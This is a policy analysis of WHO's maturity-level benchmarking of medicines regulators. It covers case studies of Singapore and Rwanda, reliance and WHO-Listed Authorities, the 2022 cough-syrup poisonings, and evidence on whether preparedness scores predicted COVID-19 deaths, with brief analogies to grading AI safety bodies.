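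According to RAPS's summary of the guidance, an inspectorate should plan its inspections in advance and use risk management principles to decide which come first. For example, it would visit a factory that makes sterile injections and has a history of contamination before one that makes throat lozenges. After the visit, it should send the company its report within its own time limit. An assessor can check each of these steps from records by comparing the annual plan with the visits that took place, then following a few cases from the inspector's findings to the company's corrections.

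In Singapore, the assessors spent two full days on each function. They compared the law, the written procedures and case files, looking for differences between what the rules required and what staff had done. Seventeen experts from other countries' regulators and six WHO representatives took part. They did the whole assessment remotely because of the pandemic.

An inspection report lists the faults an inspector found but not the ones the inspector missed, so WHO uses an observed audit, in which assessors accompany the authority's inspectors on a real inspection. The assessors focus on how the inspectors work and on their competence and attitudes. WHO normally holds the audit a few weeks or months before the main assessment and uses the results to score the relevant inspection requirements.

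The Government of Canada's *Mutual Recognition Agreement Evaluation Guide of Good Manufacturing Practices Compliance Programs* is for evaluating programmes that check manufacturers' compliance. Its checklist matches indicators to four methods: reading documents, visiting the inspectorate, visiting the laboratory and observing an inspection. In WHO's process, the observed audit is a complementary activity, and some authorities never have one. WHO would normally skip it for active members of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of inspectorates.

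Singapore's HSA reached level 4, the highest maturity level, without WHO's assessors watching its inspectors at work, although the pandemic had made travel difficult. WHO did not observe HSA's factory inspections because HSA has belonged to PIC/S since 2000. It did observe HSA's inspectors checking clinical trials, from 10 to 13 October 2022, and concluded that they worked at an advanced level. But that was eight months after HSA reached level 4, as part of a later evaluation for listing as a WHO-Listed Authority.

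Skipping the audit for PIC/S members saves a country from having two sets of experts check the same thing, but it also means that part of the evidence comes from another organisation's judgement, which may be old. HSA also helped shape the policy. When WHO consulted its member states on the evaluation, HSA asked it to recognise existing accreditations such as PIC/S membership, and HSA staff joined the working group that drafted the criteria for inspection and licensing. It makes sense for WHO to consult regulators, since they know inspections best, but HSA was helping to write criteria that it would soon be judged against.

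### Vigilance

Vigilance begins when someone notices harm and reports it, usually a doctor, hospital, company or vaccination programme rather than the regulator. In some countries, a separate centre collects the reports. A centre outside the authority needs a formal relationship with it, so WHO asks for documents on how the institutions in the system relate to each other. WHO (2019) adds in its vigilance fact sheets that countries should organise these activities according to risk.

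The optional figures include the number of reports of harm in the past year and how many were serious. A rise may only mean that doctors have learned to report harm. Shabani and colleagues found that Rwanda had a working vigilance system based on law and guidelines. The authority had fully implemented 20 of the 26 vigilance requirements (77%), had recently put four more in place, and had not begun the other two. Under-reporting of harm was still a problem, so an authority can have the legal basis, forms and procedures and still hear about only a fraction of cases.

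Staff then have to analyse the reports they receive for signals, which are patterns in the reports or other data suggesting that a product may be causing a particular harm. A single report proves little, because patients fall ill for many reasons. None of the 56 figures counts signals or measures how long staff took to detect one. WHO counts what comes before and after the analysis: the reports received, the safety alerts published, the inspections of companies' vigilance work, and the measures taken for safety reasons, such as adding warnings to labels or withdrawing a product. Assessors have to read individual cases to judge the analysis.

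Assessors can also make field visits to examine how the vigilance system operates in the places where people use medicines, and the results feed into the vigilance scores. WHO says such a visit "might be warranted" before a formal assessment. In Singapore the visit came later, from 16 to 18 January 2023, as part of the same evaluation as the observed audit. The assessors visited two public hospitals, KK Women's and Children's Hospital and Tan Tock Seng Hospital, after both had signed confidentiality agreements with WHO. They concluded that the system was robust and worked in practice.

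A visit like this can test whether a hospital that sees a bad reaction knows what to do about it, which cannot be checked from the regulator's own files. Two hospitals are a small sample, though, and the visit provides little evidence about reporting from small clinics or pharmacies.

In the later evaluation, WHO did find a weakness in a related function, market surveillance. HSA tested medicines for quality mainly by taking samples from wholesalers. It did not regularly sample retail pharmacies, which it considered low-risk because it already licensed and inspected them. WHO wanted more evidence before listing HSA for this function, so HSA wrote down its method for choosing what to test and added pharmacies to its annual sampling. None of the medicines it then sampled from pharmacies failed. Toh and colleagues present this result as a sign that the market was already under control. WHO followed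 up on the gap only after the country had reached the top of the scale.

### Rwanda's regulator in 2021 and 2022

Rwanda established its Food and Drugs Authority (Rwanda FDA) in 2018. Between November 2021 and January 2022, Shabani and colleagues assessed it against 251 of WHO's sub-indicators. The scores are the research team's own, not WHO's, and the team came from the University of Rwanda and Rwanda FDA itself. They reviewed the authority's documents and gave a questionnaire to 51 employees with expertise in regulating medicines, all of whom took part. They do not explain how they combined the 51 employees' answers with the documents into one score for each requirement.

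The team made WHO's scale more precise by asking for a record of at least two years before scoring a requirement as fully rather than partially implemented.

| Part of the system | Requirements | Full | Partial | Ongoing | Not begun | Share fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing authorisation | 35 | 29 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 83% |
| Laboratory testing | 28 | 23 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 82% |
| Licensing of establishments | 19 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 79% |
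| Vigilance | 26 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Market surveillance and control | 27 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 74% |
| Clinical trials oversight | 30 | 19 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| National regulatory system | 60 | 37 | 4 | 0 | 19 | 62% |
| Inspection | 26 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 62% |
| Total | 251 | 179 | 17 | 9 | 46 | 71% |

The differences between categories are larger than those between functions. Legal provisions reached 93%, organisation and governance 83%, and resources 76%. Quality and risk management reached only 43%, and monitoring of progress and impact 29%. Rwanda FDA had no quality management unit, although it had appointed someone in each division to take charge of the subject. According to the article, WHO reported in 2010 that only four of 26 authorities in sub-Saharan Africa had any elements of a quality management system.

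Some of the high percentages seem inconsistent with the problems that the same article describes. Laboratory testing scored 82%, the second-highest result, but the laboratory had neither accreditation under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, nor WHO prequalification. The article concludes that the laboratory was not operating as stringently as required. The laboratory also could not test all the samples that the authority collected.

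Staffing shows the same contrast. Rwanda FDA had fully implemented 32 of the 42 requirements on resources, and all 51 respondents had received basic training for their jobs. Forty-six had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, four had a master's and one had a doctorate. But the authority had too few people to carry out inspections, especially of manufacturers, and the shortage threatened to delay the registration of medicines. At the border, staff checked labels, packaging and paperwork by eye, without equipment for detecting fake or substandard medicines. The percentage of requirements an authority meets does not measure the harm from the missing ones, because some matter more than others.

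The team estimated that Rwanda FDA was at level 2. It had fully implemented 53 of the 56 requirements at levels 1 and 2 and was working on the other three. The team calculated that to reach level 3 it needed to meet 183 of the 197 requirements at the first three levels, and it had met 174.

This estimate is less certain than it looks because it adds up the requirements across the whole system, whereas WHO grades each function separately and takes the lowest level. WHO's limit on exceptions is also slightly tighter than the one used for the estimate. Three of the 56 requirements were unfinished, which is 5.4%, just over the 5% that WHO permits at levels 1 and 2 across all functions, so a strict assessor could have put Rwanda at level 1.

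The inspection results raise another doubt. The authors calculated that every requirement the authority had not begun was at level 4. Yet they list nine inspection requirements as not begun, and WHO's tool has only eight level 4 requirements for inspection. At least one of the nine must therefore belong to a lower level. Inspection could still reach level 2 if that requirement belonged to level 3, but if it belonged to level 1 or 2, both inspection and the whole system would be at level 1.

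## What does a maturity level give a country, and how many have reached level 3?

An assessment gives any government a plan for reform. A result of level 3 or above also helps a country's vaccine makers export and gives other regulators a reason to use its regulator's decisions. At the end of 2025, 62 of WHO's 194 member states had reached level 3 or held a related status that WHO counts with it, according to the programme's annual report, *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Only 19 countries had a result of level 3 or 4 from the Global Benchmarking Tool itself.

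### Why governments ask for an assessment

The institutional development plan is useful at any level because it shows finance ministries and donors which gaps need money. In 2025, WHO helped 19 countries carry out their plans and trained 488 regulators in skills the plans required. Donors and technical agencies coordinate their help through a WHO network, the Coalition of Interested Parties, which reports more than US$125 million of investment across 38 countries.

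Level 3 matters most to countries that make vaccines, because WHO does not prequalify a vaccine, or list it for emergency use, if it comes from a country at level 1 or 2. Even a company with an excellent factory there cannot sell to buyers that insist on prequalification. The market for prequalified vaccines is large, and WHO reports that more than 2.8 billion doses went to 99 countries.

Some governments also want a higher level to support local industry. Mozambique sought one so that its regulator could do more to develop a local pharmaceutical industry, according to ATNews' *WHO Urges Africa to Produce Medicine Locally*. In Ethiopia, which reached level 3 in 2025, local factories now make more than 40% of the medicine supply, according to the World Bank feature *Building Ethiopia's Pharmaceutical Future* (allAfrica, 2026). The feature also credits a special economic zone and research centres,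 so the level's contribution is unclear. Pakistan's health minister has publicly promised level 3 by April 2027, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan will achieve WHO Maturity Level 3 status by April 2027* (2026).

Most of these benefits exist because WHO, buyers and other regulators act on the result. If nobody acted on a grade for AI safety bodies, governments would have much less reason to volunteer for assessment.

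### How reliance works

WHO (2021), in a policy it has since revised, says a regulator may rely on another because it has too many applications for its experts to handle or because it lacks the expertise altogether. A level 2 authority can easily lack the expertise to assess an application for a new type of drug.

Since 2013, WHO has run a Collaborative Registration Procedure for such cases. In outline, it works like this:

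1. WHO's prequalification team or a trusted regulator assesses the medicine and the factories that make it.
2. The company applies to the national authority, which receives the full assessment and inspection reports, including the confidential parts.
3. The national authority checks that the product is the same one and considers local matters, such as storage in a hot climate.
4. It makes its own decision under its own law.
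5. It monitors the medicine once it is on sale.

The procedure can be fast. On 4 November 2025, Zambia's regulator used it to approve lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days of review. Zambia has not reached level 3. Zimbabwe, which has reached level 3, took 18 working days using the same procedure.

Those cases are not typical. WHO aims for countries to register 60% of prequalified products within 90 days. They registered 53% in that time in 2025, down from 69% in 2024. The share rose from 46% to 67% for products that a trusted regulator had approved. In total, countries made 198 registrations through the procedure in 2025, and 69 national authorities now take part for medicines and vaccines.

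Reliance suits questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as whether a drug works or a factory is clean, but it does little to show whether the tablets in a particular pharmacy are genuine. An estimated one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries may be substandard or falsified, so a level 2 authority still needs its own market surveillance and vigilance, however good the reports it receives.

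WHO relies on national regulators too, when it decides which medicines to prequalify. WHO's *PQT/MED reliance on the work of national regulatory agencies* (2025) sets out different terms for listed authorities and for those at level 3 or 4:

| | Approved by a WHO-Listed Authority | Approved by an authority at level 3 or 4 (pilot) |
|---|---|---|
| Company's application | The authority's full reports and a reduced set of documents | The authority's full reports and the complete application file |
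| Date of the authority's approval | No earlier than three years before its listing | After it reached the level |
| WHO's first response | Within 60 days | Within 120 days |
| Time for a decision after WHO receives any further information | 30 days | 60 days |
| If WHO is still not satisfied | It cancels the application | It may continue with the ordinary full assessment |

The listing must also cover at least six functions, including inspection and vigilance. WHO still reads the authority's reports at first. After prequalifying five products this way, it considers whether it can stop reading them. It already accepts approvals from ten long-standing partners, including the FDA and EMA, without requiring their reports. A good grade therefore qualifies a regulator for the arrangement, but WHO's confidence grows mainly from working with it on actual products.

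### From stringent regulators to WHO-Listed Authorities

WHO and the agencies that buy medicines for poorer countries used to rely on a different label, the "stringent regulatory authority". The Global Fund, which finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, first published a definition in 2008. A regulator qualified through membership of the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common technical requirements for medicines. In 2017 a WHO expert committee limited the label to regulators that had been members before 23 October 2015.

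Under that rule, a regulator outside the group could not qualify however well it performed, and those inside did not have to show they still deserved the label. Member states asked for an alternative that involved evaluation, according to slides from WHO (2024). WHO began moving to the new system in March 2022 and listed the first three authorities in 2023.

To become a WHO-Listed Authority, a regulator must first reach level 3 overall and meet the relevant level 4 requirements for the functions and products it wants the listing to cover. WHO then evaluates its performance by examining its decisions and other outputs, and whether it has followed international standards consistently over time. The observed inspections and hospital visits in Singapore were part of this evaluation. A regulator may use other authorities' work in a targeted way, but it cannot be listed for a function it leaves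 entirely to others.

An advisory committee reviews the evaluation and recommends whether to list the regulator. The first listing lasts five years. A renewed listing has no end date, but WHO keeps monitoring the regulator and can remove it from the list. WHO publishes the reasons for any removal.

The change has admitted regulators that the old definition excluded. Singapore, South Korea and Indonesia now have WHO-listed authorities, but none of their regulators appears as a stringent authority in WHO's *List of transitional WLAs*, which records how each regulator had earned its earlier recognition.

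The former stringent authorities had an easier route, because WHO lists them after an abbreviated performance evaluation. In May 2024 it listed 33 authorities at once, the FDA and the European network of regulators from 30 countries, which raised the total from three to 36 (WHO, *Largest number of regulatory agencies for medical products approved*, 2024). Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom brought it to 39 in August 2025 (PAHO, 2025). Australia and Indonesia followed, and the latest list, dated 22 December 2025, has 41 authorities in 38 countries (WHO, 2025).

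This total of 38 countries is twice the 19 that WHO counts as benchmarked at level 3 or 4, so at least 19 of the countries with a listed authority are not in that count. The policy saves work by letting WHO use existing evidence, but it also means that some of the world's most influential regulators have not gone through the same published grading as those of Ethiopia and Rwanda.

Other regulators are on a temporary list while they wait. This transitional status began with regulators in 56 countries and the European Union's joint system, and it ends on 31 March 2027. WHO stresses that it is not the same as being listed, but includes transitional authorities in its total of 62 countries. The 19 benchmarked countries and the 38 with listed authorities add up to at most 57, so at least five of the 62 have only transitional status.

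WHO has just started this process for medical devices. On 1 July 2026, it published an interim list of 12 authorities (WHO, 2026): Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European network, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Other countries' regulators can refer to these authorities' reviews when they approve devices, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*. WHO selected the 12 from regulators it already recognised and from the management committee of an international forum of device regulators, so it is again relying on membership, at least until it evaluates them. The interim status will expire five years after WHO publishes its guidance on those evaluations.

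### What a grade covers

A country can be at level 3 for some products and not for others. According to WHO (2026), Mozambique's grade covers "medicines and imported vaccines", as does the grade Kazakhstan received in April 2026. South Africa's covers only vaccines, including those made in the country. The South African regulator's statement, *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation* (SAHPRA, 2026), gives the scope as "vaccines (producing)".

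When a grade covers only imported vaccines, assessors did not examine how the country would oversee a vaccine factory, and they may have left out lot release altogether, as they did in Tanzania. Such a grade would not help a local company that wanted WHO to prequalify its vaccine. South Africa's grade would, but it is not evidence of how the country regulates ordinary medicines.

Listings are even more specific. In the July 2025 list from WHO (2025), Austria's regulator has one entry for medicines, which covers seven functions, and another for vaccines, which covers the same seven plus lot release. Anyone who wants to rely on a regulator can check whether WHO has evaluated the relevant work, which they couldn't do with a single number for a whole country.

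### How many countries have reached level 3

An estimate published in 2020 put 50 of WHO's 194 member states, about 26%, at level 3 or 4. In April 2022 WHO counted 56 countries at level 3 or 4, 40 at level 2 and 98 at level 1, which meant that half had only some elements of a regulatory system. The 62 countries at level 3 or 4 at the end of 2025 were 32% of the total, consistent with the estimate in WHO's revised policy that two in three regulators were still below level 3.

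WHO's latest list of authorities at levels 3 and 4 is dated 24 August 2026. The count was 19 countries in December 2025, and Kazakhstan and Mozambique have joined since, so there should now be at least 21 if none has lost its place. Mozambique is the tenth in Africa, after Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, according to *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, WebWire's copy of WHO's announcement.

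| Status | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarked at level 3 or 4 | 19 countries | December 2025 |
| WHO-Listed Authorities | 41, in 38 countries | December 2025 |
| Level 3 or 4, listed or transitional | 62 countries | December 2025 |
| African countries at level 3 | 10 | August 2026 |
| Transitional authorities for medical devices | 12 | July 2026 |

Africa has progressed faster than these totals suggest. WHO's African region, which does not include Egypt, went from one authority at level 3 in 2018 to eight in 2025, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *African health ministers adopt new strategy to bolster medical regulatory systems*. The region's health ministers have endorsed a strategy to raise that number further between 2026 and 2035.

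How long a country takes to reach level 3 depends on where it starts. Tanzania took less than a year from self-assessment. Rwanda's regulator, founded in 2018, was still at roughly level 2 in early 2022, by the researchers' estimate, and had reached level 3 by the end of 2025. The last stage can take months. WHO formally assessed Kazakhstan in September 2025 and announced the result in April 2026. South Africa first reached level 3 in 2022 and had to show four years later that it still met the standard.

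Worldwide, two countries reached level 3 in 2023, three in 2024 and one, Ethiopia, in 2025. At that average of two a year, the remaining 132 member states would take 66 years to reach it. Many small countries may never need a full system of their own if they can rely on other countries' systems, and WHO expects countries to do much of their regulating this way. These figures don't measure whether reaching level 3 makes patients safer.

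### Money and staff since 2025

The programme has had fewer resources since governments cut their development aid. WHO's member states reduced its budget in May 2025, and WHO reorganised from June to December. The department that runs benchmarking and prequalification lost 35 experienced staff, merged teams and became part of a larger division. Its director, Rogério Gaspar, called the departures a considerable loss of knowledge and capacity.

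The department also moved some of its training to the WHO Academy. It stopped investing in a quality management system for its own work, although WHO scores national regulators on theirs.

The number of assessments has not yet fallen. WHO benchmarked six countries in 2025, compared with one in 2024 and five in 2023. But countries prepare for years, so any slowdown may appear only later. WHO has also added a group of independent experts to review whether an assessment's findings support a level 3 or 4 result, as an advisory group already did for listings. Mozambique was among the first countries to go through this review.

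WHO can continue with fewer staff partly because it can borrow from a pool of 278 trained assessors from national regulators. The money comes from membership dues, which member states agreed to raise by 20% in May 2025, from manufacturers' fees for prequalification, and from donors. The fees have brought in US$144 million since 2017, but WHO has not raised them in that time and does not plan to introduce a new fee model until January 2028. The donors include Gavi, the Global Fund and UNICEF, which buy or finance medical products for poorer countries and so benefit directly when the regulators overseeing those products are reliable.

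## Do higher scores go with safer outcomes?

There is too little published evidence to tell whether medicines regulators with higher scores have safer outcomes. A review of 43 studies found no data showing that regulators had benefited from benchmarking. Scores for pandemic preparedness have had a much bigger test, because COVID-19 reached almost every country soon after assessors had scored them. Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from familiar infectious diseases. For COVID-19, the result depends on how researchers estimate deaths and which countries they compare.

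### Research on medicines regulators

*Benchmarking Drug Regulatory Systems for Capacity Building*, a review by researchers at the University of Macau, covers five assessment tools and 43 studies on benchmarking medicines regulators. The researchers searched six databases for studies published in English or Chinese up to November 2022. Eleven of the studies used WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool. The other tools include the European medicines agencies' own benchmarking scheme and a programme that measures how long regulators take to review new medicines.

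The review found no empirical evidence in the 43 studies that regulators had benefited from benchmarking. Eighteen of the studies discussed what benchmarking might achieve, which the review calls "anticipated outcomes". Seven mentioned more reliance and more similar rules between countries, four greater openness, three faster reviews and earlier access to new medicines, and four better public information or more trade in medicines. None of the 18 mentioned fewer substandard medicines or fewer injured patients.

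To show a benefit, a study would have to follow regulators for several years after an assessment and compare them with similar regulators that had not been assessed. Most of the 43 studies had other aims. Ten consisted only of questionnaires, and many of the others described one system or compared several. Six found that regulators took longer to review products than their own targets or the international average, but this does not show whether benchmarking helped anyone reduce these delays. The reviewers also warn that researchers may not have published disappointing results and that much benchmarking data is not public.

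A tool that fails to improve regulators could still measure them accurately, so the lack of evidence for a benefit leaves open whether patients are safer in countries at higher levels. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, most of whom work for WHO, write that a well-managed regulatory system protects the population from substandard and falsified products. This is plausible, since inspections and laboratory tests exist to catch such products, but their article has no data on outcomes. They credit Tanzania's regulator with considerable improvements in ensuring the quality of medicines, but give no figures for failed samples or injured patients.

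### The contaminated cough syrups

Medicinal syrups often contain glycerin or propylene glycol as a base. Manufacturers sometimes substitute diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent found in brake fluid and antifreeze, because it costs less. The body converts it into an acid that destroys kidney tissue, according to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*. In 2022, more than 300 children, most of them under five, died in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan in poisonings linked to contaminated syrups, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*.

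The table compares these countries, and India as the manufacturing country, with WHO's list of recognised regulators as of 31 March 2022, shortly before the deaths in The Gambia began. The death counts for The Gambia and Uzbekistan come from DW. Indonesia's count dates from mid-November 2022 and comes from Taylor (2022) in *Asia-Pacific Roundup*.

| Country | Part in the 2022 cases | Child deaths | On WHO's list in March 2022 |
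|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia | Imported syrups from India | 70 | No |
| Uzbekistan | Imported syrups from India | At least 18 | No |
| Indonesia | Contaminated syrups on sale | 195 | Level 3, vaccines only |
| India | Made the syrups exported to The Gambia and Uzbekistan | None reported | Level 3, vaccines only |

India and Indonesia both had the target grade, but not for the kind of product that killed the children. The Gambia and Uzbekistan had no recognition at level 3 or its equivalent. None of the four countries had a level 3 grade for medicines, so the deaths are not evidence against that grade.

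The importer brought all four contaminated products into The Gambia on 21 June 2022. Reports from doctors at a teaching hospital led the health ministry to warn the public against paracetamol syrups on 7 September, 11 weeks after the import, and against promethazine syrups on 16 September, according to *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*. The ministry stopped all imports from the manufacturer, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, on 4 October. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* reports that laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland tested samples of the drugs.

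Indonesia's regulator had a more specific gap. After more than 100 children had died, it said it was not inspecting medicinal syrups already on the market and planned to start, according to The Jakarta Post (2022). It later inspected companies, traced the raw materials and revoked the licences of two ingredient suppliers. WHO's tool covers this kind of work under market surveillance, so an assessment for medicines might have revealed the gap, unlike one for vaccines, which does not need to cover syrups.

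These cases are weak evidence that patients are safer where regulators have higher grades. About three-quarters of WHO's member states had no recognition for medicines on the March 2022 list, and nearly all of them avoided a mass poisoning that year. Dangerous products also get past highly regarded regulators. The US regulator was on WHO's list for both medicines and vaccines, but in early 2023 American authorities warned against eye drops made in India after drug-resistant bacteria caused infections, loss of sight and deaths in several states.

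In October 2024, India's health ministry announced that the country had kept level 3 for vaccines, "with highest marks in several functions", according to News On AIR (2024), the state broadcaster's news service. A year later, India had another outbreak, in which at least 24 children died after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup made by Sresan Pharma, according to Dawn's *WHO says India has much to do on toxic cough syrup*. The syrup contained nearly 45% diethylene glycol, against a limit of 0.1%, according to Bukhari (2025), in *Toxic Cough Syrup, Weak Oversight*.

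Indian states handle much of the regulation of drug manufacturers. The country has 37 regulators, and The India Forum (2025) explains that only the drug controller of a manufacturer's home state can cancel its licence. Many of the children who took Coldrif died in Madhya Pradesh, but Tamil Nadu had licensed the company that made it. Other states can prosecute a company whose samples fail, but the cases take years and rarely end in conviction. Treating India's level 3 as a measure of how safe its medicines are would overlook these weaknesses in state regulation.

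### Pandemic preparedness scores and COVID-19

Two schemes had scored countries' readiness for epidemics before COVID-19. The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a voluntary assessment, supported by WHO, of a country's capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 using publicly available information. Like WHO's tool for medicines regulators, both mostly score plans, laws, laboratories and staff. The two schemes agreed closely on which countries were well prepared, with a correlation of 0.82. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.)

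*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher preparedness scores had reported somewhat more COVID-19 deaths per million people by 1 July 2020. The correlation between scores and death rates was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE, whereas it should be negative if preparedness saved lives.

This early result partly reflects where the virus spread first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom over time. The correlation between index scores and COVID-19 death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The sample is small and covers only one region, but a study of these countries that stopped in the summer of 2020 would have found that higher scores went with higher death rates. Markovic, Salom and colleagues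 (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, also attribute much of the paradox to highly developed countries' earlier outbreaks and older populations, and to differences in how countries classified deaths.

Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, compared COVID-19 with ordinary infectious diseases. They took 91 countries with published JEE reports and adjusted for differences such as age and access to health care. Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, by roughly 3% for each percentage point of the score. They had more reported COVID-19 deaths three months into the pandemic and no clear difference after six or twelve months. (For the twelve-month result, which is not statistically significant, the article's abstract gives a negative coefficient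 and its table a positive one.)

*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* found the same contrast in 96 countries, probably using many of the same assessments. Neither study shows that the capacities measured by the JEE caused the lower death rates from ordinary diseases. Countries volunteer for the JEE, so those with published scores may differ from the rest.

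One explanation from Jain and colleagues applies to maturity scores in general. The JEE mainly assesses whether a country has policies, procedures and systems, rather than how good they are, because quality is harder to demonstrate. Routine work on measles or tuberculosis may need little more than a working system. In a pandemic, a country also has to greatly expand testing and contact tracing within weeks, and politicians outside the health agencies make many of the decisions. An AI safety body could likewise have dependable routines for testing models and still cope badly with a sudden emergency.

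### Missing deaths and older populations

A country with good laboratories gets a higher preparedness score and also detects more of its COVID-19 deaths. In April 2020, according to Jain and colleagues, the United States was approaching 4 million tests, while Nigeria, with almost two-thirds as many people, had done nearly 7,000. Any difference between the two countries' official death counts would therefore partly reflect how well each country detected deaths. This detection bias makes good systems look worse than they are.

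Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. They divided each country's reported COVID-19 deaths by a research institute's estimate of the true number. By the end of 2021, countries had reported about 39% of estimated deaths worldwide. The share was 75% in high-income countries and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. Among countries with similar incomes, a 10% higher index score was associated with death counts about 11% more complete.

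They then recalculated the relationship between preparedness and deaths in two steps. First they replaced reported deaths with estimated totals. Then they adjusted for age, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people and rich countries have older populations. The table shows how much higher or lower the death rate was for each 10% increase in the index score, after adjusting for income.

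| Death rate used | 100 days into the outbreak | 300 days into the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 9% higher |
| Estimated total deaths | 7% lower | 1% lower |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 16% lower | 10% lower |

The two corrections turn an apparent harm into an apparent benefit. Only the age-adjusted differences are hard to explain by chance, and the one at 300 days is borderline.

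An earlier analysis, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, covered 183 countries up to the end of 2021. It used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, so it did not depend on anyone diagnosing COVID-19. To adjust for age, the researchers applied American COVID-19 death rates for each age group to every country's population:

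Mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American rates for each age group

A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many deaths as it would have had if each of its age groups had died at American rates. The correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before the age adjustment, indistinguishable from zero, and −0.39 after it. After adjusting for income as well, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The worldwide average ratio was 1.79.

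The result depends on one set of estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The researchers repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and The Economist, which rely more heavily on reported deaths, and did not find the same relationship. The 2024 article has a similar weakness, because the index was related to the gap between excess and reported deaths in the institute's data but not in the other two sets. Many countries lack complete death records, so researchers cannot simply check which estimates are right. Both articles also have authors who work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

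Other researchers who tried to make countries comparable found no benefit from higher scores. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues studied 177 countries up to September 2021. After they standardised infection rates and the share of infected people who died, neither had a meaningful association with preparedness scores.

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that critics should not reject the indices so easily. They point out that most studies used simple outcomes, such as total cases or deaths by a certain date. This is a fair criticism of the early studies, whose results depended on the date chosen. But supporters of a score need to say in advance which outcomes would count against it, or no result could show that it is wrong.

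### Wealth and the quality of government

Rich countries can pay for laboratories and trained staff, which raise their scores. They can also pay for hospital beds and for support to people who stay at home, which reduces deaths whatever the score. A score can therefore go with good outcomes even if the institutions it measures contribute nothing. This confounding exaggerates how well scores predict outcomes, whereas detection bias hides real benefits.

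Wealth alone predicts Covid-19 outcomes fairly well. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) found a correlation of −0.69 between a country's rank on income per person and its rank on age-adjusted excess deaths. The study covers only selected countries with detailed death records, so this figure is not directly comparable with the −0.39 for the preparedness index in 183 countries.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly death records from 59 countries to compare deaths in 2020–2024 with the trend from 2015 to 2019. Across all 59 countries, higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but not clearly in later years. Within the advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies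 scored 58 on average and emerging ones 47, so much of the relationship across all 59 came from the difference between the two groups.

This seems to contradict the analyses by Ledesma and colleagues, in which the relationship held after they adjusted for income. Unlike the 183-country analysis, the study by Jang and colleagues used recorded deaths and needed no model to fill in missing ones. But its sample consists mostly of richer countries, and splitting it left fewer countries in each group, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The 183-country analysis includes the poorest countries, where preparedness varies most in practice and death records are worst.

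The separate parts of the index are more informative than the total. These are some of the correlations with age-adjusted excess mortality from the 2023 analysis, before any adjustment for income:

| Part of the index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Strength and quality of laboratories | −0.14 |
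| Exercises to practise response plans | −0.12 |
| Staff trained in epidemiology | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

General qualities of a country had the strongest relationship with survival. Laboratories, trained staff and practised plans, which most resemble the requirements in WHO's tool for medicines regulators, had the weakest. The last four correlations in the table are too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Laboratories may still be useful, since a single item is a crude measure and a country may need several capacities at once for any of them to help. But these results suggest that a preparedness score can predict outcomes mainly because it includes a measure of how well the country is governed.

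The same problem would affect a score for AI safety bodies. Wealthy, well-governed countries would probably have better-staffed bodies and might also have fewer serious incidents for other reasons, such as better computer security in hospitals and power grids. Researchers would have to compare similarly wealthy and well-governed countries to show that the score itself was useful.

### Rare disasters

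Even with perfect data on wealth and deaths, a researcher needs enough disasters to compare. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* reports at least 15 major outbreaks of diethylene glycol poisoning since 1937, or about one every six years worldwide. If every country had faced the same risk, the 19 countries that WHO had benchmarked at level 3 or 4 by December 2025 would together have had about one outbreak every 60 years. They could go decades without one even if their levels made no difference. Outbreaks have been more frequent since 2022, but there are still too few, in too few countries, to separate the effect of a regulator's level from luck.

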